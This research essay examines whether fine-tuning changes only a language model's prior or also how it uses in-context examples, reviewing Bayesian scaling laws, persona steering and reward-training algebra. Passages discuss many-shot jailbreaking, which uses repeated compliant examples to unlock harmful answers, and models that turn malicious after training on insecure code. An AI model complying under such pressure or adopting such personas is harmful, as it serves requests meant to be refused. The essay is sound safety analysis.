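# Does fine-tuning change only a language model's prior, or also how it uses context?

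## What a change of prior is, and what it predicts

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text before it. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token across a huge body of text, including books, web pages, code and forum arguments. This produces a base model, which will continue almost any document in almost any voice. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on a much smaller, more targeted dataset to produce a tuned model. An instruct model is one tuned to follow instructions.

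Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate target answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on people's choices between two answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on those choices.

Models also adapt without any change to their weights. When a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, a capable model will often carry on with the task. This is called in-context learning, and each example is called a shot.

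Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, but it is less obvious what changes in the process that produces that behaviour. Suppose a tuned model refuses a request that its base model would have met. Tuning may have changed only the model's prior, making a refusal more likely before the prompt has any influence, while the prompt still affects the output as much as it used to. In that case, a long enough prompt should bring the old behaviour back, whether or not that is desirable. Tuning may instead have changed how the model uses the prompt, and then even a long prompt might not bring the old behaviour back.

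### In-context learning as inference

The terms for distinguishing these possibilities come from a Bayesian account of in-context learning that Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning this way. Their opening example is a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, puts the most probability on "Polish", although nobody trained it to answer nationality quizzes.

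Their explanation starts from the fact that documents hang together. A short online biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a network that has picked up on the type of document will predict its next words better than one that hasn't. The type is a latent concept: something the text never states but which shapes all of it. A prompt full of examples is an odd sort of document, yet it still carries evidence about a latent concept, and the prediction follows by averaging over the candidates:

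p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the last factor is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept). Here p(concept) is the prior, the probability of the concept before the prompt is taken into account, and p(prompt | concept) is the likelihood, the probability of the prompt if that concept were the right one.

Xie and colleagues proved that this works in a simplified world where each document comes from one of a family of hidden Markov models (simple generators that step through unseen states and emit tokens). Over n examples, the ratio of a wrong concept's likelihood to the right one's is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number for every wrong concept, the weights of the wrong concepts shrink exponentially and nearly all the weight goes to the right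 one. But prompts are unnatural text. Biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump adds an error. The proof holds when the information in each example outweighs that error. It also requires that the right concept be in the family, that the prior give some weight to every concept, and that the model fit its pretraining data perfectly. The group then trained small networks on synthetic text of this kind. Both Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and an older recurrent design learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

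None of this involved fine-tuning. And real models meet the assumptions roughly at best, so whether they are Bayesian at all is a matter for measurement. As bookkeeping, though, the picture is very handy. Take just two concepts, a target behaviour and its alternative, and work with odds (the ratio of their probabilities) on a logarithmic scale. Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

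In log-odds, zero means the target and the alternative are equally likely, +2 means the target has a probability of about 88%, and −3 means about 5%. The prior is included once, and the prompt adds to it.

### Prior, likelihood and evidence rate

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave instruct models prompts containing questions of the form "is this something you would say?", each with the answer a psychopathic character would give. After enough of these examples, the model also answers new questions as that character would. Fine-tuning could affect this process in three places.

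Fine-tuning could lower the prior on a character, so that the character starts out as a less probable author of the answers. It could damage the likelihoods, meaning the model's knowledge of how such a character talks, so that even a prompt that leaves no doubt about which character is answering would produce a poor imitation. Or it could lower the evidence rate, which is how much each additional shot moves the log odds.

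For a perfect Bayesian learner, the evidence rate is the average log-likelihood ratio per shot (the r of the proof), so with independent examples the log odds should climb in a straight line. In real models, Bigelow and colleagues found that the evidence from N shots grows more slowly, as N raised to some power below one, which they fit from data. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, instead fit an efficiency coefficient. They used it to ask whether post-training (another name for fine-tuning) only reweights the prior over tasks or also changes knowledge of the tasks. When the rate is fitted separately, damaged likelihoods and a lower rate can both flatten the curve. But a model with intact knowledge and a low rate still reaches the same ceiling after more shots, while a model that has lost the knowledge levels off lower.

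The hypothesis under examination, the prior-only account, is that fine-tuning changes the prior and leaves the likelihoods and the evidence rate as they were.

### An illustration with shots

The following numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic. Let

log odds = b + g × √N

where N is the number of shots, b is the log prior odds and g sets the evidence rate. The square root is the form Bigelow and colleagues use with their power set at one half. The behaviour switches, in the sense of becoming likelier than its alternative, when the log odds cross zero, at N = (−b/g)².

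| Case | 0 shots | 9 shots | 36 shots | 64 shots | 100 shots | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning (b = −3, g = 1) | −3 | 0 | +3 | +5 | +7 | 9 shots |
| Prior lowered (b = −8, g = 1) | −8 | −5 | −2 | 0 | +2 | 64 shots |
| Evidence rate halved (b = −3, g = 0.5) | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | +1 | +2 | 36 shots |
| Evidence rate zero (b = −3, g = 0) | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | never |

Lowering the prior and halving the rate both delay the switch. Someone who tested only at 9 shots, before and after tuning, would see the behaviour go from even odds to rare in either case, and might well report that the model "learns less from context". At 100 shots the two kinds of tuning give the same log odds, +2. One measurement at a fixed N cannot tell them apart, however precise it is, but the rest of the curve can. With no shots, the lowered prior gives −8 and the halved rate still gives −3. Past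 100 shots, the model with the lowered prior has the higher log odds.

The squaring also makes shot counts misleading. The prior in the table fell by less than a factor of three on the log scale, but the number of shots needed rose sevenfold, from 9 to 64. A reader who sees only the shot counts may think the model's ability to learn changed drastically, even though g stayed the same.

Bigelow and colleagues produced something very like a pure change of prior without any training. They used activation steering, in which they averaged a model's internal activity on texts that show a trait, subtracted the average on texts that don't, and added a multiple of the difference while the model ran. They predicted that steering would add the same constant to the log odds at every number of shots, which would shift the learning curve left or right without changing its shape. When they fitted this formula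 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (an open model from Meta) on five persona datasets, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data. The formula held only for moderate amounts of steering, and in at least one other model steering had no clear effect. These results show that constant shifts occur in real networks and can be measured. Fine-tuning may not produce them, though, because it can alter every weight.

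### When reward training is a pure change of prior

For training with a reward, algebra gives a partial answer. RLHF in its usual form does not simply maximise reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why: the best possible solution would then put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. So developers add a penalty for drifting away from the base model, and they measure the drift by KL divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each answer, and average that over answers drawn from the tuned model. It is zero only if the two models agree everywhere. Training then maximises

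average reward − (1/β) × KL(tuned ‖ base)

where a large β means a weak penalty. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the optimum, for a prompt x and an answer y with reward r(x, y):

tuned(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to one. (Korbak and colleagues divide the reward by β where Dierking and colleagues multiply, so a large β in one paper is a small one in the other.) The proof takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a compact version. Call the distribution on the right-hand side q. Substituting it into the objective gives

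(1/β) × log Z(x) − (1/β) × KL(tuned ‖ q)

Training does not affect the Z(x) term, so the objective is best when the KL term is zero, which happens only when the tuned model equals q.

Now sort the answers by the latent concept each one expresses, assuming that one can read the concept off the answer, as with a yes or a no in the persona tests. Suppose the reward depends on that concept and nothing else, so that every answer expressing concept c earns R(c). Add up the probabilities of all the answers under each of two concepts, c and c′, and take the ratio. Z(x) cancels, leaving

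log odds after tuning = log odds before tuning + β × (R(c) − R(c′))

The added term does not contain x, so it is the same for a bare question and for a prompt with a hundred shots, and it changes b but not g. The relative probabilities of the answers within each concept don't change either, so the model keeps its knowledge of how to express the concept. This is a pure change of prior. It explains the drop in b from −3 to −8 in the illustration, which is what a one-point penalty on the behaviour produces when β = 5.

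The result doesn't hold when the reward depends on the prompt. A typical safety reward favours refusing dangerous requests and helping with safe ones. The shift is then β × (R(c, x) − R(c′, x)), which has opposite signs for the two kinds of request, so no single change of prior can produce it. Similarly, a reward for agreeing with the examples in the prompt, if it increases with the number of examples, adds a term that grows with N and so raises g. Training on such a reward would change how the model uses context, even though it would reach the optimum of the same objective.

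An intermediate case is probably the most common, since answers expressing the same concept rarely earn identical rewards when some are better written or longer. Dierking and colleagues show that if every answer from one perspective earns at least Δ more than every answer from the opposing one, tuning multiplies the odds of the first perspective by at least exp(β × Δ). The actual shift can be larger, by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. Even the minimum can be large. With β at 50, a reward gap of only 0.1 gives a factor of about 148.

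The word "prior" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. Korbak and colleagues describe KL-regularised training as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and the formula for the optimum supports this description for any reward. Their prior is a distribution over complete texts, whereas the prior in the prior-only account is a distribution over latent concepts before the model sees the prompt. Training with any KL-regularised reward is therefore a Bayesian update of the base model, but it is guaranteed to be a change of prior over concepts only if the reward ignores the prompt.

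The formula describes an optimum, which actual training runs may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the Bayesian reading holds as training converges. It also cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that an explicit KL penalty yields no more true reward than stopping early at the same distance from the base model. Korbak and colleagues add that a network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. The limited coverage of training prompts seems the larger problem here, because the objective averages only over those prompts. If training includes no hundred-shot prompts, the formula does not constrain how the tuned model responds to them, and its behaviour there depends on how the network generalises.

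DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the same condition on the reward applies to it. SFT has no corresponding condition. Its loss is lowest when the model gives the target answer with probability one, whatever probability the base model gave it, and the shift in log odds is then infinite. The base model's behavior survives SFT only where training stopped short of that point or did not affect that behavior. The SFT loss does not require a constant shift, so finding one would be an empirical result.

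### The persona selection model

The best-known current view close to the prior-only account comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a network to simulate a large cast of characters, and that fine-tuning draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the paper's formal statement, pretraining yields a distribution over personas. Each training episode, which consists of an input and the answer to it, then raises the weight of hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted the answer and lowers the weight of those that predicted the opposite. The result is still a distribution, and the prompt conditions it further. In the terms used above, the posterior from training serves as the prior for the conversation.

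Marks and colleagues find the evidence from odd generalisation most telling. Models trained to insert security holes into code go on to produce text expressing a wish to harm people, although the training data never mentioned harming anyone. The same code has no such effect if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. This makes sense if how training changes the network depends on what each episode implies about its author, since inserting holes unasked suggests malice rather than obedience. Marks and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that the same internal directions mediate a change of character whether it comes from training data, a system prompt or examples in context.

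They don't claim that the Assistant persona accounts for everything an AI assistant does. Fine-tuning can also teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling Anthropic's tools, which no character in the pretraining data would know. Nor do they claim that the Assistant is one consistent character across contexts. Their example is many-shot jailbreaks, prompts that give the model many examples of compliance until it complies with a harmful request. In their reading, the examples give the model overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything, which is what the illustration predicts for a model with a low b and an intact g. They also accept that models sometimes drop out of character and can simulate a character clumsily.

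So the view is looser than the prior-only account, because it includes more than selecting a persona, which is a change of prior. Refining a persona or giving it new skills changes what text it produces, and so changes the likelihoods. Marks and colleagues also discuss a strict version, on which fine-tuning only conditions the base model on the training episodes, and they judge it "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. One reason is a coin-flip experiment. The prompt, written in the user's voice, assigns a pleasant task to heads and a repugnant one to tails, and stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued one such prompt with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the tuned model favoured whichever side was assigned the task it prefers, while its base model stayed near even. A model that only predicted text, with a new idea of the Assistant's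 character, would have no obvious reason to favour one result of the user's coin flip. Marks and colleagues do offer possible explanations that are consistent with pure text prediction, for instance that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes.

The word "selection" can also hide whether only the prior has changed. *R2A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) builds on the persona selection model and divides behaviour into selecting a persona state and realising it in a full answer, which is close to the split between prior and likelihood. But in *R2A*, selection happens after the model has taken in the task. The same persona instruction helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and in the paper's analysis the shift in selection itself depends on the task. If fine-tuning works like that, it could accurately be called persona selection without being a constant change of prior.

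In a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter objected that most of the evidence would have fit the theory equally well had it come out the other way. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the commenter argued, so a model that learned to write it and stayed pleasant would also have fit. A co-author of the post replied that the code looks egregious. He also cited a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said the opposite result would have been much harder to explain. The commenter accepted the bird example but maintained the objection to the rest of the evidence, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. That seems a fair request, and the prior-only account is better able to meet it because its claims are narrow enough to be shown false.

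### Four tests

The most direct test of whether fine-tuning changed only the prior is to compare the base and tuned models across many contexts. If it did, the difference in log odds should be the same in all of them. The comparison has to use log odds because the same shift in log odds can produce very different changes in probability. A shift of −5 takes a behaviour from 50% to 0.7%, from 99.9% to 87%, and from 1% to almost nothing, which are drops of about 49, 13 and 1 percentage points. Many published comparisons report accuracies or rates, and an uneven pattern in them isn't evidence against a change of prior unless the unevenness remains after conversion to log odds.

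A change of prior should also leave the slope unchanged, so the two models' curves should be parallel on the log-odds scale as the number of shots, N, varies. Testing this requires several values of N in a range where neither model is near 0% or 100%. The power of N also needs care, because the tuned model could accumulate evidence along a curve of a different shape, and a fit that forces both models to share a shape could wrongly attribute that difference to b or g.

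The most important test in practice is whether the suppressed behaviour returns when the prompt contains enough evidence, as the prior-only account predicts. Recovery is only weak evidence for that account, because the model with the halved evidence rate also recovers, and does so sooner in the illustration. Failure to recover would be strong evidence against it, but only if the prompt included enough shots. With g = 1, a prior of b = −30 would take 900 shots to overcome, so an experimenter who stopped at 200 would wrongly conclude that the behaviour was gone.

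The remaining test is to examine the network's internals. If fine-tuning leaves the use of evidence alone, the components that process the context in the base model should do the same job in the tuned one. The Bayesian formula doesn't require this, because two different mechanisms could produce the same curve, so a match is supporting evidence and a mismatch is a reason to re-examine the behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into separately interpretable features, mostly still work when researchers train them on a base model and apply them to its tuned version. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the tuned model, and many of those related to matters like refusal. They warn that features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would find mostly reuse because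 their tools are better at detecting it.

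## Learning curves fitted before and after fine-tuning

Arora and colleagues fitted learning curves before and after fine-tuning, using a formula with one parameter for the prior and others for everything else. They did this first with small models they had trained and tuned themselves, then with the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They concluded that real instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge", but their fitted parameters don't support a conclusion that strong.

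### The Bayesian scaling law

Suppose a model is choosing among several tasks. It gives each task a prior ρ, and under each task it gives the examples in the prompt some probability P. Arora and colleagues simplify by treating all the examples as identical, so that one number stands for the average example. After n examples, Bayes' rule gives each task a weight proportional to ρ × Pⁿ, and the model's probability for the next example is the average of the P's under those weights. With just the demonstrated task (+) and everything else lumped together (−), the law is

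p(n) = [ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn)]

P₊ is the probability that the demonstrated task assigns to its own examples, which measures how well the model has learned the task. P₋ is the probability that the alternative assigns to those same examples. K, the efficiency coefficient, accounts for the fact that one example can count for more or less than one full Bayesian update. Arora and colleagues added it because an example can run to many tokens and some examples are more informative than others.

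The formula is easier to read when rearranged:

log posterior odds = log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + K × log(P₊/P₋) × n

p(n) = P₋ + (P₊ − P₋) × posterior probability of the demonstrated task

The law describes an S-shaped curve with a floor at P₋ and a ceiling at P₊. The evidence rate is K × log(P₊/P₋), so a lower K does not by itself mean that the model learns less from each example.

With no examples, the rearranged formula gives ρ₊P₊ + ρ₋P₋, a value that many combinations of prior and floor could produce. If the curve is already rising at the first shot, the floor never appears in the data, so a lower prior can fit as well as a lower floor.

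### Small models tuned toward one task

Arora and colleagues ran a controlled test on the kind of synthetic text that Xie and colleagues had introduced. Five hidden Markov models, each used equally often, generated the training documents. The networks had the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and ranged from 1 to 16 layers and from roughly 8 to 114 million parameters. Each was trained with about the same amount of compute. Arora and colleagues scored the networks by the probability they assigned to the correct last token in each example. Networks with one or two layers did not learn in context, so the results come from the deeper ones.

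The experimenters had set the true prior at one fifth for each task, so they could check the fitted priors against it. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform. K rose as individual examples got longer, which makes sense if longer examples carry more information.

They then tuned the models toward the first of the five tasks. In the SFT runs, the models trained only on text from that task, in seven amounts ranging from 1% to 100% of the text used in five passes over the pretraining data. The prior stayed the same up to a threshold amount and then jumped to the favoured task. The threshold was higher for larger models. With light tuning, most of the change was in the prior, as the prior-only account predicts.

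Heavier tuning also changed the models' knowledge. P₊ fell for the four disfavoured tasks, so even a prompt full of examples from one of them no longer restored the earlier accuracy on that task. The tuning data contains no text from those tasks, so nothing in the SFT loss preserves that knowledge. Arora and colleagues write that the probabilities began to change after about the same number of SFT examples at every model size, while the prior took more examples to change in larger models. If so, the range of SFT amounts that change only the prior is narrower in larger models, or doesn't exist. But they also describe the suppression as slower in larger models, so the order of these changes is uncertain.

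The DPO runs are a sharper test because each prompt was just a start-of-text marker. The preferred continuation came from the favoured task and the rejected one from any of the other four, so the implied reward depends on which task a text belongs to and cannot vary with the prompt. According to the algebra of reward training, fine-tuning under this condition should change only the prior and leave the model's knowledge of all five tasks intact.

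The trained models did not behave as the algebra predicted. DPO lowered P₊ for all the tasks, including the favoured one. Arora and colleagues attribute this to a known flaw in DPO. Its loss depends on the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected text, so the loss can improve while both become less likely, as long as the rejected text falls further. The lost probability goes to text that the training pairs don't cover. Since the favoured task wins every comparison, widening the gap always improves the loss, and training has no finite optimum.

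Heavier tuning also made the curves harder to fit. Arora and colleagues measure the error of a fit as a share of the average probability in the curve. For the 16-layer models, the error of the Bayesian law rose from about 5% at the lightest DPO dose to 12% at the heaviest. The three rival curves they tried also fit worse. Arora and colleagues present this as an effect of DPO, but their tables show a similar rise under SFT, from 3% to 11% for 16 layers. Part of the rise may come from how the error is calculated, because suppressing four tasks out of five lowers the average that the error is divided by. The fitted parameters are least trustworthy at the heavy doses, where the models' knowledge of the tasks seems to be changing.

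### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

The comparison of real models used six sets of questions. CREAK contains commonsense claims to be judged true or false, and LogiQA is a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning. Three persona sets cover machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The sixth set contains harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, scored by the probability the model assigns to a stock opening to a compliant answer.

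In the fits, the instruct model has a lower prior than the base model on the three personas and on harmful compliance. With enough shots, its posterior still puts nearly all the weight on the unwanted behaviour in each case. Arora and colleagues infer that alignment lowers the prior on harmful behaviour but does not change how learnable that behaviour is in context.

The saturation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fit of this kind could hardly have produced a posterior that levelled off halfway. In the law, the posterior log odds rise linearly whenever K is positive and P₊ exceeds P₋, so the posterior always approaches one eventually. The fitting procedure also forces P₊ to exceed P₋. The data do determine how many shots saturation takes and how high the ceiling is.

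The paper's appendix compares K and the ceilings for both models. The fit gives two ceilings for each persona, one for the trait and one for its opposite.

| Questions | K, base | K, instruct | Ceiling P₊, base | Ceiling P₊, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| LogiQA | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61 and 0.62 | 0.99 and 1.00 |
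| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53 and 0.62 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 0.99 and 1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

Instruction tuning changed every parameter in the table. K fell to between a quarter and two fifths of its base value on the personas, more than doubled on harmful requests, and rose about 46-fold on LogiQA. The ceilings changed just as much. If instruction tuning had changed only the prior, each instruct column would match its base column.

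The lower K on the personas does not by itself show a lower evidence rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the trait gives its typical answer with probability P₊ and the alternative gives that same answer with probability 1 − P₊. For one of the two machiavellianism ceilings, the base model then gains 0.160 × log(0.609/0.391), or about 0.07, per shot, and the instruct model gains 0.067 × log(0.992/0.008), or about 0.32. The instruct model's gain is more than four times as large, although its K is less than half as large. The appendix does not list the fitted P₋, so the actual ratio could be quite different.

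The base model is an unreliable baseline here. Its ceiling of 0.53 on true-or-false questions is about chance, as is its ceiling of 0.23 on a four-option test, and its persona ceilings are not much better than a coin toss. Arora and colleagues note that the base model's performance degrades as the prompt grows. When a base model has hardly learned a behaviour from examples, comparing a tuned model with it can't show that tuning left the learning intact.

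The row for harmful requests is the hardest to reconcile with the prior-only reading, because the curve levels off lower after fine-tuning, as we would expect if the model had lost knowledge. The lower ceiling could also arise because the instruct model complies in different words from the stock opening. Or the context window may have ended before the curve levelled off, in which case the ceiling is an extrapolation. The fits are also poor on this set. The Bayesian law's error for the instruct model is 19%, against about 2% on the personas, and for one of Google's small Gemma models the error is larger than the average probability being fitted.

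The evidence still supports the claims that the instruct model starts out less inclined to the unwanted behaviours and that examples move it toward them. Both are compatible with a change of prior alone or with a change of prior plus several other changes, but the results in the appendix fit the second description better.

### How much depends on the choice of curve

Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with three non-Bayesian curves: a power law, a power law with bounds, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of shots. Across seven instruct models and all six sets of questions, the average error was 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the plain power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

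The Bayesian law extrapolated better than its rivals on the synthetic tasks. When fitted to the first 5% of a curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best. This supports the law, since a wrong functional form often fits the data it was given but predicts poorly beyond it. But when fitted to the first half of the curve, the rivals did slightly better in most of the models. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The logistic curve has no parameter that represents a prior, so one could use it to describe the same data without saying anything about priors.

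The law may be wrong about how log odds change with the number of shots. On each of the three persona sets, its error for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the largest of the four curves, though all the errors were small. The law makes log odds rise linearly with the number of shots, but Bigelow and colleagues, using the same model and personas, found that they rise more slowly than that. If the true relationship is curved, fitting a straight line will distort the estimates of ρ, K and P.

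Anil and colleagues (2024) found that standard SFT and reinforcement learning shifted the intercept of these power-law curves but not the exponent. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) contrast this with their own result, in which training aimed at many-shot jailbreaking did change the slope.

An unchanged exponent doesn't establish that the evidence rate is unchanged, because the power law describes the negative log probability of the behaviour, whereas a change of prior adds a constant to the log odds. In the invented example from the table of shots above, tuning lowers the log prior odds from −3 to −8 and changes nothing else. Between 9 and 100 shots, the negative log probability falls about 760-fold before tuning and about 40-fold after it. On logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, the tuned model's line is much flatter, so changing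 only the prior has changed the exponent. The two measures agree only where the behaviour is already close to certain both before and after tuning. The finding is therefore good evidence that ordinary tuning doesn't stop examples from working, but weaker evidence that it changes only the prior.

### Does in-context learning follow Bayes' rule?

All of these fits describe learning in Bayesian terms. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue directly against this description in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have, whatever its prior, when the order of the data doesn't matter.

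A learner that has seen 50 flips of a coin can estimate the probability of heads on flip 51. It can also generate flips 51 to 74 itself, estimate the probability of heads on flip 75, and average that estimate over many repetitions. If the learner is Bayesian, the two probabilities must be equal, because the flips it generates come from its own beliefs and contain no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If a model's average prediction drifts as it reads flips it generated, no combination of prior and likelihood can reproduce its behaviour on this kind of data.

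Falck and colleagues ran the test on coin flips, numbers from a bell curve and a simple diagnostic task in words, with models that included Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several generations of GPT. With 50 observed flips and 25 generated by the model, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more frequent with 100 generated flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on the bell-curve data, as did both models tested on the diagnostic task. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

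The failures over long runs cast less doubt on the fitted learning curves than they might seem to. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Those failures also concern what a model does with its own output, whereas the learning curves measure how it responds to examples that someone else supplied. The bell-curve result is harder to explain by accumulated errors, because the run the model generated was only half as long as the observed data.

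Another of their tests measured how fast uncertainty shrinks, which bears directly on the evidence rate. A learner's uncertainty should shrink at a known rate as data accumulate, but it shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. This is consistent with the slower-than-linear growth of log odds that Bigelow and colleagues found.

Falck and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin flips than the largest GPT-3. If so, this is strong evidence against the prior-only account, because a Bayesian learner keeps the martingale property whatever its prior. But these models differ in much more than their tuning, and the study did not compare any base model with a tuned version of the same model.

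Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) partly defended the Bayesian view in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They asked a range of open models to predict coin flips, first with no examples and then with increasing numbers of them. All the models started out biased toward heads. Three examples brought them much closer to the true odds, but even 100 did not close the gap completely. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating and err mostly because of bad priors.

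The defence is partial because the updating they found needs an extra parameter. They gave models a sequence of 100 coin flips in which the probability of heads changed halfway from 75% to 25%, and compared the models' predictions with those of a Bayesian learner that forgets. This learner multiplies its counts so far by a discount factor γ before each new flip. A γ of 1 is ordinary Bayesian updating, and all the fitted values were below 1.

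Three of the models were fitted in both base and instruct versions, which gives one of the few direct measurements of how tuning affects the weighing of evidence. The discount γ fell from 0.88 in the base model to 0.47 in the instruct model for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.49 to 0.31 for Gemma 2 2B, but rose from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral 7B. A learner with discount γ can hold at most 1/(1 − γ) flips' worth of evidence, so the limit fell from about 8 flips to fewer than 2 for Llama and rose from about 3 to 11 for Mistral.

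A different prior can't explain the lower values of γ, since γ governs how long evidence keeps affecting the model's predictions. Gupta and colleagues interpret the lower values as a greater readiness to switch behaviour when new evidence comes in, which may well be what developers want from an assistant. But the evidence is thin. There is only one fitted number per model, the direction of the change differs among the three pairs, and forgetting is sensible when the coin's bias changes halfway through.

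More recent work confirms that tuned models update in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven instruct models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, one coin flip per turn for 100 turns. The models' predictions for different coins moved apart, as they should, but the smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, and the larger ones frequently overshot toward 0 or 1. The study included no base models, so the results can't show whether tuning caused either error. Falck and colleagues had proposed training models toward Bayesian behaviour. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) has since examined models trained that way and found that their choices do come closer to the Bayesian ones.

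The prior-only account can still fit most of this evidence if it is taken as a claim about learning curves. Tuning could shift the curve of a model that forgets too fast or overshoots, provided the model does so equally before and after tuning. The Llama and Mistral discount factors are a problem for this account because they change with tuning.

### What a fitted change of prior looks like

Activation steering remains the clearest case of a pure change of prior, and the full formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to it is

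log odds = a × m + b + g × N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of shots, and a, b, g and α are four numbers fitted for each persona.

We would expect this form if a network represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, and the log odds of the concept depend on how far the activity extends in that direction. Steering adds m steps along the direction whatever the prompt, so it adds the same amount to the log odds each time.

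Bigelow and colleagues obtained their correlation of 0.98 by fitting the formula at some steering strengths and predicting the curves at strengths they had left out. They also used the formula to predict how many shots it takes for the persona to take over, and these predictions correlated with the observed crossing points at 0.97. The second figure is more persuasive because the crossing point is sensitive to both the prior and the slope, while curves that all climb from near 0 to near 1 will correlate well even when their slopes differ somewhat. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and steering usually worked in only one or a few layers of the network.

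Researchers cannot simply repeat this for fine-tuning, for two reasons. First, in steering, an experimenter can set m to any value and know exactly what has been added to the network, so they can leave some settings out and predict them. Fine-tuning has no equivalent single setting, because two training runs of different lengths differ in millions of weights at once. Second, the theory behind the constant shift assumes that the rest of the network stays the same. Steering meets this assumption by design, but fine-tuning can change how the network processes the examples, and even which direction represents the concept. Bigelow and colleagues also tested only instruct models, so their data contain no comparison with a base model.

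One could follow the steering experiments more closely by saving a model at several points during fine-tuning, measuring the learning curve at each, and fitting all the curves with the same g and α but letting b vary. If this shared fit predicted checkpoints left out of the fitting about as well as a fit with every parameter free, the prior-only account would have the kind of support for fine-tuning that it now has for steering. Arora and colleagues had the right data for a similar test in their synthetic runs, with seven amounts of fine-tuning per model, but they fitted each case separately and left all the parameters free.

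Even such a test would need to define the prior carefully. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models predict the values of an unknown curve from a few points on it, before and after tuning on curves of one smooth type. Both SFT and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lowered the error at every number of points, bringing it closer to that of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this problem. A Gaussian process starts from a prior over curves, which also determines how much one point reveals about its neighbours. Each point reveals more if the prior favours smooth curves than if it favours jagged ones. When there are many possible concepts, a change in the prior over them can therefore look exactly like a change in the evidence rate.

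The same applies to personas. "Not psychopathic" covers many characters. If fine-tuning gives more weight to the kindest of them, a single psychopathic answer becomes stronger evidence against the whole group, and the slope of the two-concept curve rises even though only the characters' weights have changed.

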